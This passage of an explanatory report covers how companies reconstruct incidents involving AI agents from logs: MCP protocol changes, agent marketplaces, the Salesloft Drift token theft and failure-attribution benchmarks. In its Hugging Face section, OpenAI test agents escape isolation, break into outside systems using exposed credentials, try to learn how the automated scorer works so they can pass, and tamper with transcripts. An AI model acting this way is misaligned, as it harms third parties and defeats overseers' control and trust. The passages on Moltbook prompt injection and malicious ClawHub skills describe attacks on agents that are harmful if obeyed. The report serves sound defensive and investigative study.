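Customers were much less able to investigate this fault themselves than users of postmark-mcp were. Suppose the pump manufacturer and its supplier both kept their plans in Asana, and the supplier's assistant received part of the manufacturer's production plan. The manufacturer's own logs would contain no record of this, because the supplier made the request and Asana's server answered it. The supplier's host would have the data in a tool result, but an employee who read only the model's summary might not realise that some of the data belonged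 to another company.

Only Asana had a record of both which account made each request and which customer owned the data returned. Customers could ask Asana for logs and metadata for their MCP users, so they depended on the company responsible for the fault to tell them what had happened. Asana also asked customers to review what they had received through the server and delete anything that wasn't theirs. Deleting the data protects its owner, but it can also destroy the recipient's evidence of what leaked unless someone notes the details first.

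### How the July 2026 revision changes a server's records

MCP's revision of 28 July 2026 changes what each request contains, and so what a server can log. Under the previous version, the client and server first exchanged their names and supported features in a handshake. The server then issued a session ID, which the client attached to every later request. The Model Context Protocol project's post on the release candidate shows the same tool call with and without the handshake and session ID.

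The new version is stateless, so the server can understand each request without remembering earlier ones. Each request includes the protocol version and the client's capabilities. According to the list of changes from Model Context Protocol (2026), clients should also identify themselves in each request, but this isn't required. An investigator who finds a single log entry can now read it without searching for the handshake that preceded it. However, the identification gives only a program's name and version, which the program supplies itself. The server's operator still needs the login credential to find out which company or person was behind a call.

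Without session IDs, it can be harder to group related calls. Suppose the supplier's agent asks the carrier for a price, books a lorry and later checks where it is. Previously all three requests could share a session ID. Now the carrier's tool can return a quote number, which the model passes back when it makes the booking. The project calls such a number an explicit handle. Handles appear in the tool's arguments and results, so both companies can log them, and a quote number means more to a person than a session ID does. But the server's developer has to provide the handle. Otherwise, the carrier's log may show three separate requests linked only by the credential, addresses and times.

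The revision can also leave two log entries for one intended action. If a connection breaks before the result arrives, the client has to send the call again as a new request with a new ID. The carrier may already have booked the lorry, so two similar entries could mean one booking or two. A tool can also produce two entries when it needs more information, such as the user's confirmation of a price. The server returns the question, and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached. The server can match these two requests later if it includes its own identifier in the data that the client sends back.

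For calls over the web, the tool's name now also appears in a header, a labelled line before the main content of a request. *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28* (Körbächer, 2026) explains that a company's gateway, the checkpoint its traffic passes through, can use the header to limit how often agents run a particular tool. Previously the gateway had to open and interpret the whole request. A server can also ask clients to copy chosen arguments into headers. Körbächer warns that gateways must check the protocol version before relying on the headers, because older versions don't guarantee that the headers match the content.

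A gateway could therefore keep a simple record of every remote tool that a company's agents use, including tools that nobody reported installing. The gateway would not have exposed postmark-mcp's blind copy, because the server added it after receiving the call. Programs on the user's own computer also commonly exchange messages with the host directly, without web headers.

Another change lets hosts store a server's list of tools and reuse it for a period the server sets, so an agent may act on a tool description the server has since changed. To explain the agent's choice, an investigator needs the description the model read at the time, which the host has to save.

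### What replaces MCP's logging feature

Earlier versions of MCP also let servers send log messages to the client. A carrier's server could report that a depot was slow to respond, for example, and the client could set the minimum severity of messages the server sent. The July revision deprecates this feature, so it still works but new software shouldn't adopt it. Under the new version, servers can send log messages only for requests that ask for them. A later revision could remove the feature as early as 28 July 2027, according to the project's register of deprecated features (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

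According to the Model Context Protocol proposal behind the change, established logging tools do the job better, and the feature made every client and server more complicated for little benefit. For servers on the user's own computer, the proposal recommends writing to standard error, a channel for diagnostic messages that the host can save. For other servers, it recommends OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for collecting logs and performance data. The revision also standardizes the names of the fields that carry trace identifiers between systems.

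For a remote server, these replacements may leave the customer with fewer records. The old feature sent messages to the client over its existing connection. With OpenTelemetry, the server's operator decides where the data goes, which is normally to the operator's own systems. *Deprecated features*, in the Model Context Protocol's documentation for its Python software kit, confirms that "nothing in-protocol replaces" the old feature. A customer that wants the carrier's logs after a failed booking will have to ask for them or secure the right to them by contract.

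Little is lost, because the old feature was never a reliable audit record. The project identified it as one of three features with the weakest adoption for their complexity, and the server's code determined what it reported. The server's code also determines what the replacements report. With standard error, postmark-mcp's messages would have gone to the victim's own computer, but the developer who added the blind copy also controlled what the package wrote to the log.

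## Agent marketplaces: review before listing and visibility during use

The operator of the npm registry couldn't see what postmark-mcp did after each download. Some marketplaces for agents and tools also run the software they list, so their operators can log calls between companies that can't see each other's records. These logs could help an investigator, but they also give the operator a great deal of confidential information.

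### What a marketplace operator does

A marketplace operator decides which products to list and what to check before listing them. It provides search and ratings to help buyers choose, and it can remove a product that proves unsafe. Business marketplaces usually handle billing too, and some offer hosting.

To review a product, a marketplace operator needs a description and perhaps a copy of the software. It learns from billing who bought the product and, if the price depends on use, how much they used it. The operator can see what a customer asked an agent to do only if it hosts the agent or carries its messages. Anthropic can see some of this activity for the tool servers in its directory because its own applications call them.

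Amazon Web Services (AWS) added AI agents and tools to its marketplace in July 2025. According to AWS (2025), sellers can mark a product as supporting MCP or A2A to help buyers find it. AWS's buyer guide, *AI agent products*, describes two arrangements the pump manufacturer could choose between if it bought its purchasing agent there. In one, the vendor runs the agent and the manufacturer sends it requests over the internet. In the other, the manufacturer runs the agent in its own AWS account from a container, a package with the program and the files it needs.

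### What AWS checks and what it records

AgentCore Runtime is AWS's hosting service for agents and tool servers. To list an agent that will run on it, the seller gives AWS the container, documentation, usage examples, a support contact and prices. These items include no separate entry for the language model, the prompt or the other companies the agent contacts, although the documentation may mention them. AWS's *AMI and container product usage instructions* also require sellers of container products to tell buyers where the product stores sensitive information and how it encrypts data.

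An AWS operations team reviews each submission and can return it for changes before publication. AWS also regularly scans containers for security vulnerabilities. It can restrict a product if the seller doesn't fix a problem in time, according to AWS News' *How to improve the security of your product catalog in AWS Marketplace* (2023). Sellers can ask AWS for an extension or dispute a finding.

A vulnerability scan looks for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. It could easily miss deliberate behaviour such as the blind copy in postmark-mcp, which used an ordinary feature of email. The scan also needs a copy of the software, so it can't detect changes a vendor makes to an agent that runs on the vendor's own systems.

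Billing gives AWS a limited view of use. Since October 2025, sellers of products for AgentCore have been able to charge by use (AWS, 2025). *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a summary of a talk by Kevin Kennedy and Doug Mbaya, describes a demonstration in which an agent used up a buyer's licences according to whether each query was standard or premium. Sellers also receive reports and data feeds on their transactions (AWS, *Go to market*). Such records might show that the manufacturer's agent handled 40 premium queries on 2 February, but they wouldn't show that one of those queries led to an order with a field named "deadline".

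When someone sends an A2A message to an agent on AgentCore, the service authenticates the caller and passes the message on unchanged. AWS could therefore record who called, when, and what they sent, but its guide for sellers doesn't describe a central archive of these messages. The guide also advises sellers to keep sensitive data out of their logs. Following that advice protects the manufacturer's price ceiling, but an investigator who wants to know why the agent accepted a price may find that figure, the most important one, missing.

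A host can also add identifiers that link calls. AgentCore attaches a session ID to any MCP request that arrives without one, and a client that reuses the ID stays in the same session. MCP's July 2026 revision dropped session IDs from the protocol, so host-added identifiers could become more useful to someone reading the logs.

| Arrangement | What the marketplace operator can see | What the seller can see | What the buyer can see |
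|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue that only distributes software | The listed files and perhaps the number of downloads | Nothing after the download, unless the software reports back | Whatever its own computer logs |
| AWS Marketplace, agent run by the vendor | The listing, the purchase and any metered use | Requests, the agent's context and its tool calls | Its own requests and the answers |
| AWS Marketplace, container on AgentCore in the buyer's account | The listing, the purchase and any metered use; its hosting service also carries the calls | Transaction reports and anything the container sends back | Requests, answers and the logs in its account |

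The manufacturer's choice of arrangement therefore affects what it can investigate after a late delivery. If the vendor runs the purchasing agent, the manufacturer has to ask the vendor for the agent's context. If the manufacturer runs the container itself, it can keep that context, provided the software makes it available. Neither arrangement gives the manufacturer the supplier's records.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

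ClawHub is a catalogue that only distributes software. It offers add-ons called skills, which contain instructions and often code, for OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that people run on their own computers. In early 2026, Oren Yomtov of Koi, the company that had exposed postmark-mcp, examined all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub with the help of his own OpenClaw bot. Koi (2026) judged 341 of them malicious, about 12%, and attributed 335 of these to what appeared to be a single campaign.

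Koi doesn't set out a formal test for calling a skill malicious. Yomtov checked every finding, and Koi grouped the 335 skills because they used nearly identical tactics. Koi followed their installation commands to the attackers' server and analysed the program it delivered. It also published the names of all 341 skills so other researchers could check its work. Its category counts add up to 345, which suggests it counted a few skills twice, but the difference is too small to matter.

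Most of these skills told the user to install a second program first. A skill for summarising YouTube videos, for example, came with professional-looking documentation and a list of prerequisites. Mac users had to paste a command into the terminal. The command downloaded Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month and that collects passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Windows users had to download a password-protected ZIP file, whose contents antivirus scanners could not read. Someone who reviewed only the files on ClawHub would have found instructions and links but no malware, because the malware was on other websites.

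The remaining six skills used other techniques. Two appeared to search a prediction market as promised, but during a normal search they also ran a command, hidden around line 180 of the code, that opened the computer to remote control. Another, presented as a weather tool, sent the agent's configuration file, which can contain login credentials, to an outside address.

ClawHub didn't run the skills, so its records would not have shown these thefts. Other companies' records could also be misleading. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, warns that a malicious skill can act through the agent's logged-in accounts. If the pump manufacturer's agent had such a skill, the skill could send the supplier a forged order using the manufacturer's real credential, and the supplier's log would list the manufacturer as the buyer.

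Koi counted listings and does not report the number of victims. A catalogue can increase the number of victims by displaying a malicious listing prominently. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenSourceMalware found 14 fake skills that attackers had uploaded to ClawHub within days, and that one reached the front page.

Other counts of malicious skills differ. Unit 42 cites a Bitdefender report that found malicious code in about 17% of the skills it analysed from the first few weeks. By 16 February ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, and Koi had found 824 malicious ones, or just under 8%. These figures come from different samples and dates, so they don't show whether the catalogue was becoming safer. According to Digital Applied's *OpenClaw ClawHub Security* (2026), the security company Snyk found that 283 of 3,984 skills exposed passwords or keys in the model's context, a fault that a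 careless developer can cause without bad intent.

Koi sent ClawHub the full list of malicious skills for removal. According to OpenClaw Launchpad's *ClawHub Malicious Skills Report* (2026), ClawHub responded by adding automatic scanning by VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, and a feature for reporting skills. The site names no author, but Digital Applied also reports a partnership with VirusTotal. The scanning can catch known malware inside a skill but may miss harmless-looking text that sends users elsewhere for the malware. User reports help only after someone notices a problem.

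Koi also released Clawdex, a skill that checks other skills against Koi's database. By mid-February it had found fake security scanners among the malicious skills, so users who wanted protection had to know which scanner to trust.

### Moltbook's planted instructions

Moltbook, a Reddit-like site where AI agents post, comment and vote, opened on 28 January 2026. It isn't a marketplace, but its records can include exchanges between agents, which a marketplace catalogue doesn't. Riegler and Gautam (2026), in *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem*, analysed 19,802 posts from about the first 72 hours. They found that 506 (2.6%) contained instructions for the agents that read them, a technique called prompt injection.

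One account, "thehackerman", wrote 60 of the posts, 59 of which were duplicates. It asked agents reading them to vote for the post and follow a particular account, and it included the web requests that would do so.

Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing agent read Moltbook for news about metal prices and obeyed one of these posts. The manufacturer's log would show a single odd request to follow an unknown account. The supplier's log might show a similar request a day later. Employees at either company could easily dismiss their own agent's request as a glitch, and neither company would know about the other's. Someone who could search the whole site would find the same text in dozens of places.

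Reid and colleagues use Moltbook to make this point, writing that each organisation sees "a small local anomaly". But their account of instructions spreading between companies is hypothetical. Neither they nor Riegler and Gautam identify a company whose agent obeyed one of the posts.

Riegler and Gautam counted attempts, so their evidence doesn't support their description of the techniques as effective. Moltbook's operator was in a better position to learn whether the techniques worked, because if an agent had acted on a post's instructions, its vote or follow request would have reached the operator's servers. If the operator had kept the necessary logs, it could have checked whether agents followed the account soon after reading the post.

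The figure of 506 also depends on the sample and on what counts as an injection. The researchers covered nearly half of the site's posts but only about 1% of its comments, and they don't explain how they decided which posts qualified. In *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Keane (2026), a master's student, analyzed 137,014 items from Moltbook and classed about 10% as injections.

Finding the same text in many places doesn't reveal who is responsible for it. In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, Riegler explains that people had instructed the most manipulative agents to behave as they did. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who linked more than 1.5 million registered agents to only about 17,000 people. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* warns that one person can run many agents and deny owning them.

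The same trick can distort a marketplace's ratings. A dishonest seller could register many agents and have them recommend one another, which would look to a buyer like praise from independent customers. An operator that verified who owned each account could discount these ratings, but a buyer who saw only account names could not.

### What a central operator can detect

A central operator may also notice problems that arise without planted instructions. Reid and colleagues describe an online marketplace where each seller's agent learns that competitors match its price cuts and often follow its price rises. Prices settle above the competitive level even though the agents never exchange a message. The operator can see prices moving together, although no seller's log contains an agreement to raise them.

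The cited evidence comes from German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by roughly 36% after the stations adopted pricing software. The software didn't use language models, but the case shows that such a pattern can appear without direct communication between sellers.

Matching prices are weak evidence of collusion on their own, because the sellers may all be reacting to the same rise in costs. To tell the difference, the operator would want to know why each agent raised its price. Reid and colleagues suggest that a marketplace's rules could require sellers to share their monitoring of their own agents. The operator would then receive much more confidential information than it needs to list products and collect payments.

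If the operator finds a problem, it may be able to act faster than the participants could together. It can suspend an agent or pause trading automatically. Reid and colleagues also propose a cooling-off period before deals become final, which would give people at both companies time to review them.

The operator still can't see what happens outside its platform. Reid and colleagues cite a demonstration by Zenity Labs in which planted instructions led an OpenClaw agent to accept messages from an attacker over Telegram, a separate messaging service. The attackers on ClawHub also sent users to other websites. In the parts order, a marketplace that hosted the negotiation might see the agents exchange the word "deadline" but miss the supplier's call to the carrier.

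### What participants give up

Moltbook's posts were public, so searching them for planted instructions barely reduced participants' privacy. But in a private negotiation such as the parts order, an operator that hosted both agents could hold the manufacturer's price ceiling and the supplier's lowest acceptable price. Even if it only carried the agents' messages, it might be able to estimate both figures over many orders. Reid and colleagues note that a trading partner can infer private information from patterns of refusal and concession, and the operator could compare negotiations across all participants. If it also sold competing products, it could use what it learned against them.

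A security breach at the operator could expose many companies at once. Tenable's *I pretended to be an AI agent on Moltbook* (2026) reports that Moltbook's database was compromised, and according to The Decoder, the breach put high-profile users at risk.

Central records may also be unreliable. Reid and colleagues cite a disclosure that Moltbook let people edit any existing post without logging in. An investigator who found a harmless post in the archive could not assume an agent had read the same text. Companies can check the operator's version if they keep their own copies of what their agents read, so a central archive shouldn't replace the participants' logs.

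The operator also gains power over the participants. Reid and colleagues recommend hiding the thresholds for some automatic pauses so that agents can't learn to stay just below them. If the operator suspends a seller's agent, the seller may then be unable to check whether the operator applied its own rule correctly. An operator that also settles disputes may hold the only complete record of the case it is judging.

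An operator can look for some patterns without storing everything. To find identical posts, it needs only the account name, the time and a digital fingerprint of each post (a short code calculated from the text). An attacker could avoid this check by changing a word in each copy, and Reid and colleagues warn that planted instructions can change as they spread.

Participants can also pool information about patterns without sharing the underlying data. In a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift, 13 banks improved fraud detection this way while keeping customer data private. This works for fraud that recurs at several banks. But the pump manufacturer needs to know how the supplier's agent interpreted one word in one order, which shared patterns would not reveal.

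## The Salesloft Drift breach: reconstructing an incident from several companies' records

Salesforce sells software for keeping customer records and runs a marketplace of products that connect to those records. One of these was Drift, a chat agent for sales teams. In August 2025 human attackers used credentials they had stolen from Drift to copy data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. The chat agent did not misbehave and was not tricked, and the theft would have worked just as well if Drift had contained no language model. But agents often need standing access to other companies' systems, and anyone who steals that access can pass for the agent.

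### How Drift reached its customers' records

The sales software company Salesloft had bought Drift the year before the breach, according to The Record. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that later published a detailed account of its losses, used Drift to let website visitors contact it (Cloudflare, 2025).

Drift connected to Salesforce through OAuth, a standard that lets one online service use a customer's account at another without learning the password. Suppose the pump manufacturer adds Drift to its website. An administrator approves the connection once, and Salesforce issues Drift an access token, a string of characters that Drift attaches to every request. A second string, the refresh token, lets Drift get a new access token when the old one expires, so nobody at the manufacturer has to log in again. Salesforce checks that the access token is valid and permits the request,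 but it can't tell from the token alone whether the request came from Drift or from someone else with a copy.

Drift held many customers' tokens for Salesforce and other services, including email. A thief who got into Drift's systems could therefore enter many companies' accounts without attacking those companies directly.

### From the first break-in to the last notice

The dates below come from Salesloft's statements, Cloudflare's account and *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, a report by Google's threat-intelligence team (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025).

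| Date in 2025 | Event | Who could know of it then |
|---|---|---|
| March to June | Attackers use Salesloft's GitHub account | Salesloft |
| By 8 August | They copy customers' tokens from Drift's systems on AWS | Salesloft |
| 8 to 18 August | They copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts | Salesforce, and each customer from its Salesforce logs |
| 9 August | They open a few customers' email accounts at Google | Google |
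| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce cancel Drift's tokens | Both companies, and readers of a notice on Salesloft's website |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare | Cloudflare |
| 26 August | Google publishes clues that customers can search for | Everyone |
| 28 August | Google warns that the theft went beyond Salesforce | Everyone |
| 2 September | Cloudflare notifies its own customers | Those customers |
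| 6 to 7 September | Salesloft discloses the break-in that began in March | Everyone |

The attackers spent months inside Salesloft's GitHub account, where they downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows, according to a Salesloft statement quoted by SecurityWeek. These are ordinary events in a software company's account, so GitHub had little reason to question them. Salesloft's customers could see none of this. CyberScoop reported in September that Salesloft had still not explained how the attackers got into the account or what they did in its environment.

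Once the attackers had the tokens, they sent requests to Salesforce from their own machines rather than through Drift, so Salesloft's logs would not necessarily have recorded the theft. The evidence was in Salesforce's records of each customer's account.

Cloudflare gave an almost minute-by-minute account of the theft. At 22:14 UTC on 12 August, the attackers logged in to its Salesforce account with the Drift connection's credential and listed the kinds of record it contained. Over the next two days they studied how Cloudflare organised its support cases and looked up Salesforce's limits on automated requests. Cloudflare believes they wanted to stay within those limits to avoid detection. They returned on 16 August to count the cases. The next day they logged in from a different address, copied the text of the cases in just over three minutes, and deleted the export job 24 seconds later.

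The deletion removed the main evidence, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs. Larsen and colleagues found similar deletions elsewhere and told customers that these had not affected the logs.

Salesforce saw these requests as coming from an application the customer had approved. CyberInsider points out that the attackers used valid credentials of the kind customers grant to Drift. They first logged in to Cloudflare's account from an address belonging to AWS, where Drift also had systems, so the address may not have looked strange either. Other details were more suspicious. Some requests identified the sending program as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher", and a website chat agent would rarely need to export every support case at once.

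Cloudflare might have caught the export if it had set alerts for large exports and unfamiliar login locations, as it now advises companies to do. However, it adds that traffic between two outside suppliers is difficult to log. The stolen data went from Salesforce to the attackers without crossing Cloudflare's network, so monitoring that network would have missed it.

Like Postmark, Salesforce could have looked for a pattern across its customers, in this case the same few addresses logging in to many unrelated accounts. Neither Google's report nor Cloudflare's account explains who first noticed the theft or how.

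### The notice that let customers search their logs

Salesloft stopped further theft through Drift's Salesforce connections when it cancelled the tokens on 20 August, but it didn't tell each victim that data had been stolen. Cloudflare writes that it had no indication at the time that the cancellation might concern its own data. It received direct notice three days later, 11 days after the attackers' first login. Throughout that time, Cloudflare had useful evidence but no reason to examine it. Asana's customers had been in a similar position during the 12 days between when Asana discovered a bug and when it notified them.

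Every Drift customer could start investigating from Google's report of 26 August, which listed network addresses and program names the attackers had used. It also listed the logs to search, including the Drift connection's logins and the queries run on the account. Google advised customers to ask Salesforce for the attackers' exact queries as well, since a customer's own logs might not be enough.

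The list of addresses served as a shared identifier. Google calls the attackers UNC6395 and Cloudflare calls them GRUB1, but two of the addresses in Google's list are the ones Cloudflare recorded during the theft. This is strong evidence that both companies were describing the same campaign. The other 18 addresses in Google's list are exit points of Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. Many people share these exit points, so a match with one of them would be weaker evidence.

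Salesloft's first warning was also too narrow. It indicated that the theft had not affected customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August Google confirmed that the attackers had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection, and it told customers to treat every token stored in Drift as potentially stolen. Companies that had checked only their Salesforce logs then had to check the other services they had connected to Drift.

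Some companies never received a direct notice. Elastic, a software company that used Drift, had not been notified of any impact but began its own investigation after the public reports. It found that its Salesforce records were untouched but that one email account had been exposed through Drift. It would have missed this exposure if it had taken the lack of notice to mean it was unaffected.

Cloudflare's own customers had even less access to the evidence. Some had pasted passwords or access tokens into support requests, which Cloudflare stored in Salesforce. These customers couldn't see Cloudflare's Salesforce logs and might never have heard of Drift. Cloudflare searched the stolen text, found 104 tokens for its own services and replaced them all. It saw no suspicious use of them. But if a customer had pasted in a password for another company's system, only that customer could change it and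 check whether anyone had used it.

Cloudflare notified these customers on 2 September, 16 days after the export and 10 days after it learned of the breach. It used the interval to work out whose data the attackers had taken and what the data contained. An earlier, vaguer warning would have let customers replace their passwords sooner, though many would have done so unnecessarily. The delay was risky because Google judged that the attackers mainly wanted credentials and had searched the stolen data for them. On 9 August, three days before their first login to Cloudflare's Salesforce account, the attackers had tested a token belonging to one of Cloudflare's customers. The token was invalid. Cloudflare could not establish where they had found it, but suggests another Drift customer as one possible source.

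The most common figure for the size of the breach comes from Google's threat-intelligence team, which told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. By early September, only 22 companies had confirmed that they were affected, according to a later article in The Hacker News (2025). Google counted organisations that might have lost data, while the 22 companies had investigated and chosen to disclose that they were affected. The true number probably lies between the two, and Cloudflare also writes of hundreds of victims. Google was not fully independent of Salesloft, which had hired Google's subsidiary Mandiant to help investigate.

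### The Hugging Face incident, in which agents did act without authorisation

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the agents in ExploitGym, an internal test of its models' hacking abilities, and they escaped an environment it had meant to isolate from the internet.

No protocol linked these agents to Hugging Face, which had neither given them a task nor accepted one from them. The case is therefore poor evidence of how A2A or MCP performs, but it helps show what two companies can establish by comparing records when neither knew that their systems had been in contact.

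Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) drew on more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous system had carried out the attack and which credentials it had touched, but did not know which model the agents used. It considered both a hosted model with its safeguards defeated and a freely downloadable one. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* calls this account "the victim's view".

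Hugging Face had trouble analysing even its own log. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

### Four days from disclosure to a match

The day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company yet knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. According to OpenAI's August technical report, nothing at that point linked the alert to Hugging Face.

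OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations on 20 July. OpenAI's staff had preserved files from an outside storage account that the agents had used, and found Hugging Face credentials in those files. They told Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack, so both companies might have been investigating the same incident. Hugging Face added that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account, which made a coincidence much less likely.

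Hugging Face's evidence thus included a server name that pointed to OpenAI, but the published accounts don't establish when Hugging Face found the name or whether the company recognised it. The name alone would not have settled who was responsible, because a criminal who had broken into OpenAI could also have attacked from one of its servers. OpenAI could check what its agents had been doing, and the next day it announced that its models had carried out the attack (OpenAI, 2026).

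In a later update, on 28 July, OpenAI reported that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident. It said it would continue to notify the services' owners directly. Its August report identifies one of these services only as "Organization 1", so outsiders can't ask that company what its records contain.

### What each side's records supplied

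Hugging Face published a fuller reconstruction in late July, covering about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes it at length. Much of the evidence came from a third party's computing environment that the agents had used as a base. Hugging Face recovered logs from this environment while stopping the attack, then matched them with its own platform's logs.

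On 26 August OpenAI published its technical report, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a separate investigation carried out with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' runs and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged.

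| Question | Evidence from Hugging Face's side | Evidence from OpenAI's side |
|---|---|---|
| What customer content did the agents open? | Five datasets, apparently connected with the test | Some of the copied material, in the agents' messages and outside storage |
| Which models ran the agents? | Unknown on 16 July | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model |
| How many agents took part? | Activity from many short-lived computing environments | About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages |
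| Why did they attack? | An inference from their actions | The reasoning that the agents wrote as they worked |

Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI gave the same explanation on 21 July. But after reading the agents' reasoning, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could get a passing score on tasks that were often impossible. Either motive would lead an agent to look for files about the test, so Hugging Face could hardly have used its logs to tell which one the agents had.

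Wijk and colleagues' conclusion is the better supported of the two, but written reasoning is an imperfect guide to why an agent acted. The agents had also tampered, on a small scale, with parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated. The investigators lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity, and they had so much text to analyse that they delegated much of the work to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. The Drift investigators didn't report any tampering with their logs, since the attackers had deleted jobs but left the logs intact.

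The investigators' access depended on OpenAI's consent. They spent six days at its offices, and OpenAI twice invited them back to clarify questions and provide more data. They took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They state that, except where the report notes otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that they weighed the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators when deciding how to draft and redact the report.

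The investigation also had a narrow scope. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for an analysis of only 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say the agreed period started on 26 June, but almost all the transcripts they reviewed date from 7 July or later. OpenAI's own investigation was outside their scope, and they didn't see its report before publication, so the two August reports don't verify each other.

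That leaves the earlier warnings largely unexamined by outsiders. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. On 27 June, for instance, two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face, a monitoring tool raised an alert. OpenAI's staff correctly traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, but nobody outside the company has published an independent account of why they didn't.

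## Experiments on finding the faulty agent from full and incomplete records

The Hugging Face investigators had AI agents do much of their reading. Several research groups have tested how well language models do this kind of work on smaller cases by giving a model the record of a failed job and asking which agent was responsible and at which step the job went wrong. The researchers ran all the agents and held all the logs, so most of their results show how hard it is to find the fault even when no company withholds records.

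### Two definitions of the decisive step

A failed run may contain several mistakes, some of them harmless. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) calls an agent's mistake decisive if the run would have succeeded had the mistaken action been replaced with a correct one and the later steps followed from it. In the paper's notation, Z(τ) is 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, so a mistake by agent i at step t is decisive if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0, where τ′ is the corrected run. If a run has several decisive mistakes, the earliest one counts.

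*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent misses it. The paper attributes the failure to the checker, because the system could still have recovered until the checker missed the error.

Under these definitions, different companies could be at fault in the order for valve housings. The manufacturer's purchasing agent sent a deadline without specifying whether it meant arrival or dispatch. If an investigator counts that as a mistake, the manufacturer's agent is at fault under Zhang and colleagues' rule because it acted first. But the housings could still have arrived on time until the supplier's agent missed the last chance for an earlier collection, so the supplier is at fault under Chen and colleagues' rule.

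*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that analysts may reasonably attribute the same failure to different steps. Researchers can accept more than one answer, but two companies in a dispute over a lost weekend shift need to know who pays.

### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. A program called CaptainAgent produced 126 of the systems by creating a team of agents for each question. The other is Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents with specialities such as web browsing and reading files.

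Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels and settled these by discussion.

The researchers then tested three ways of using a language model to find the same answers. In one, the model read the whole log at once. In another, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it found. In the third, it repeatedly split the log in half and kept the half that seemed to contain the mistake. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, reading the whole log was best for naming the agent and was right 53.5% of the time. Reading step by step was best for finding the faulty step, but it was right only 14.2% of the time.

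Guessing at random would name the right agent in 29% of the automatically assembled teams, which are small, and in 12% of the Magentic-One cases. The models therefore found useful evidence about which agent was at fault, but much weaker evidence about the step. In the automatically assembled teams, the model that read the whole log found the right step less often than random guessing would. In the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods scored close to zero.

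The methods did better on groups of failures. Across the Magentic-One logs, all three identified the agent that caused the most failures. A marketplace operator with hundreds of failed jobs could use such a result to choose which agent to inspect first, but not to settle a dispute over one order.

Researchers have since tried many other methods. Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, statistically analyse repeated runs of the failed task to find the action responsible. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes another method, StepFinder, which replaces the language model with a small trained model. These methods are hard to rank because the studies use different models, cases and scoring rules.

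*POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) reports that its recommended method, run with newer models from 2025 and 2026, named the right agent in 48% to 55% of 121 Who&When cases. GPT-4o had scored 51% on the automatically assembled teams, also without knowing the correct answer to the original question. The scoring rules differ, but these figures show no large improvement in naming the agent.

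### What a full trace adds

Who&When's logs contain the agents' outputs but generally not their inputs. If an agent searches for flights on the wrong date, the log may not show whether the agent misread the date or received the wrong one. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers couldn't reliably identify the cause of at least 21% of the failures from the outputs alone.

The TraceElephant benchmark contains 220 failed runs from Captain-Agent, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent. SWE-Agent is a single agent that repairs software, and the researchers treated its planning and tool-using parts as separate components. Software placed between each system and its language model recorded every request and response.

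The first three columns below show what the two kinds of record contain. The last applies the same list to the parts order.

| Information | Output-only record | Full trace | What the manufacturer has for the supplier's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
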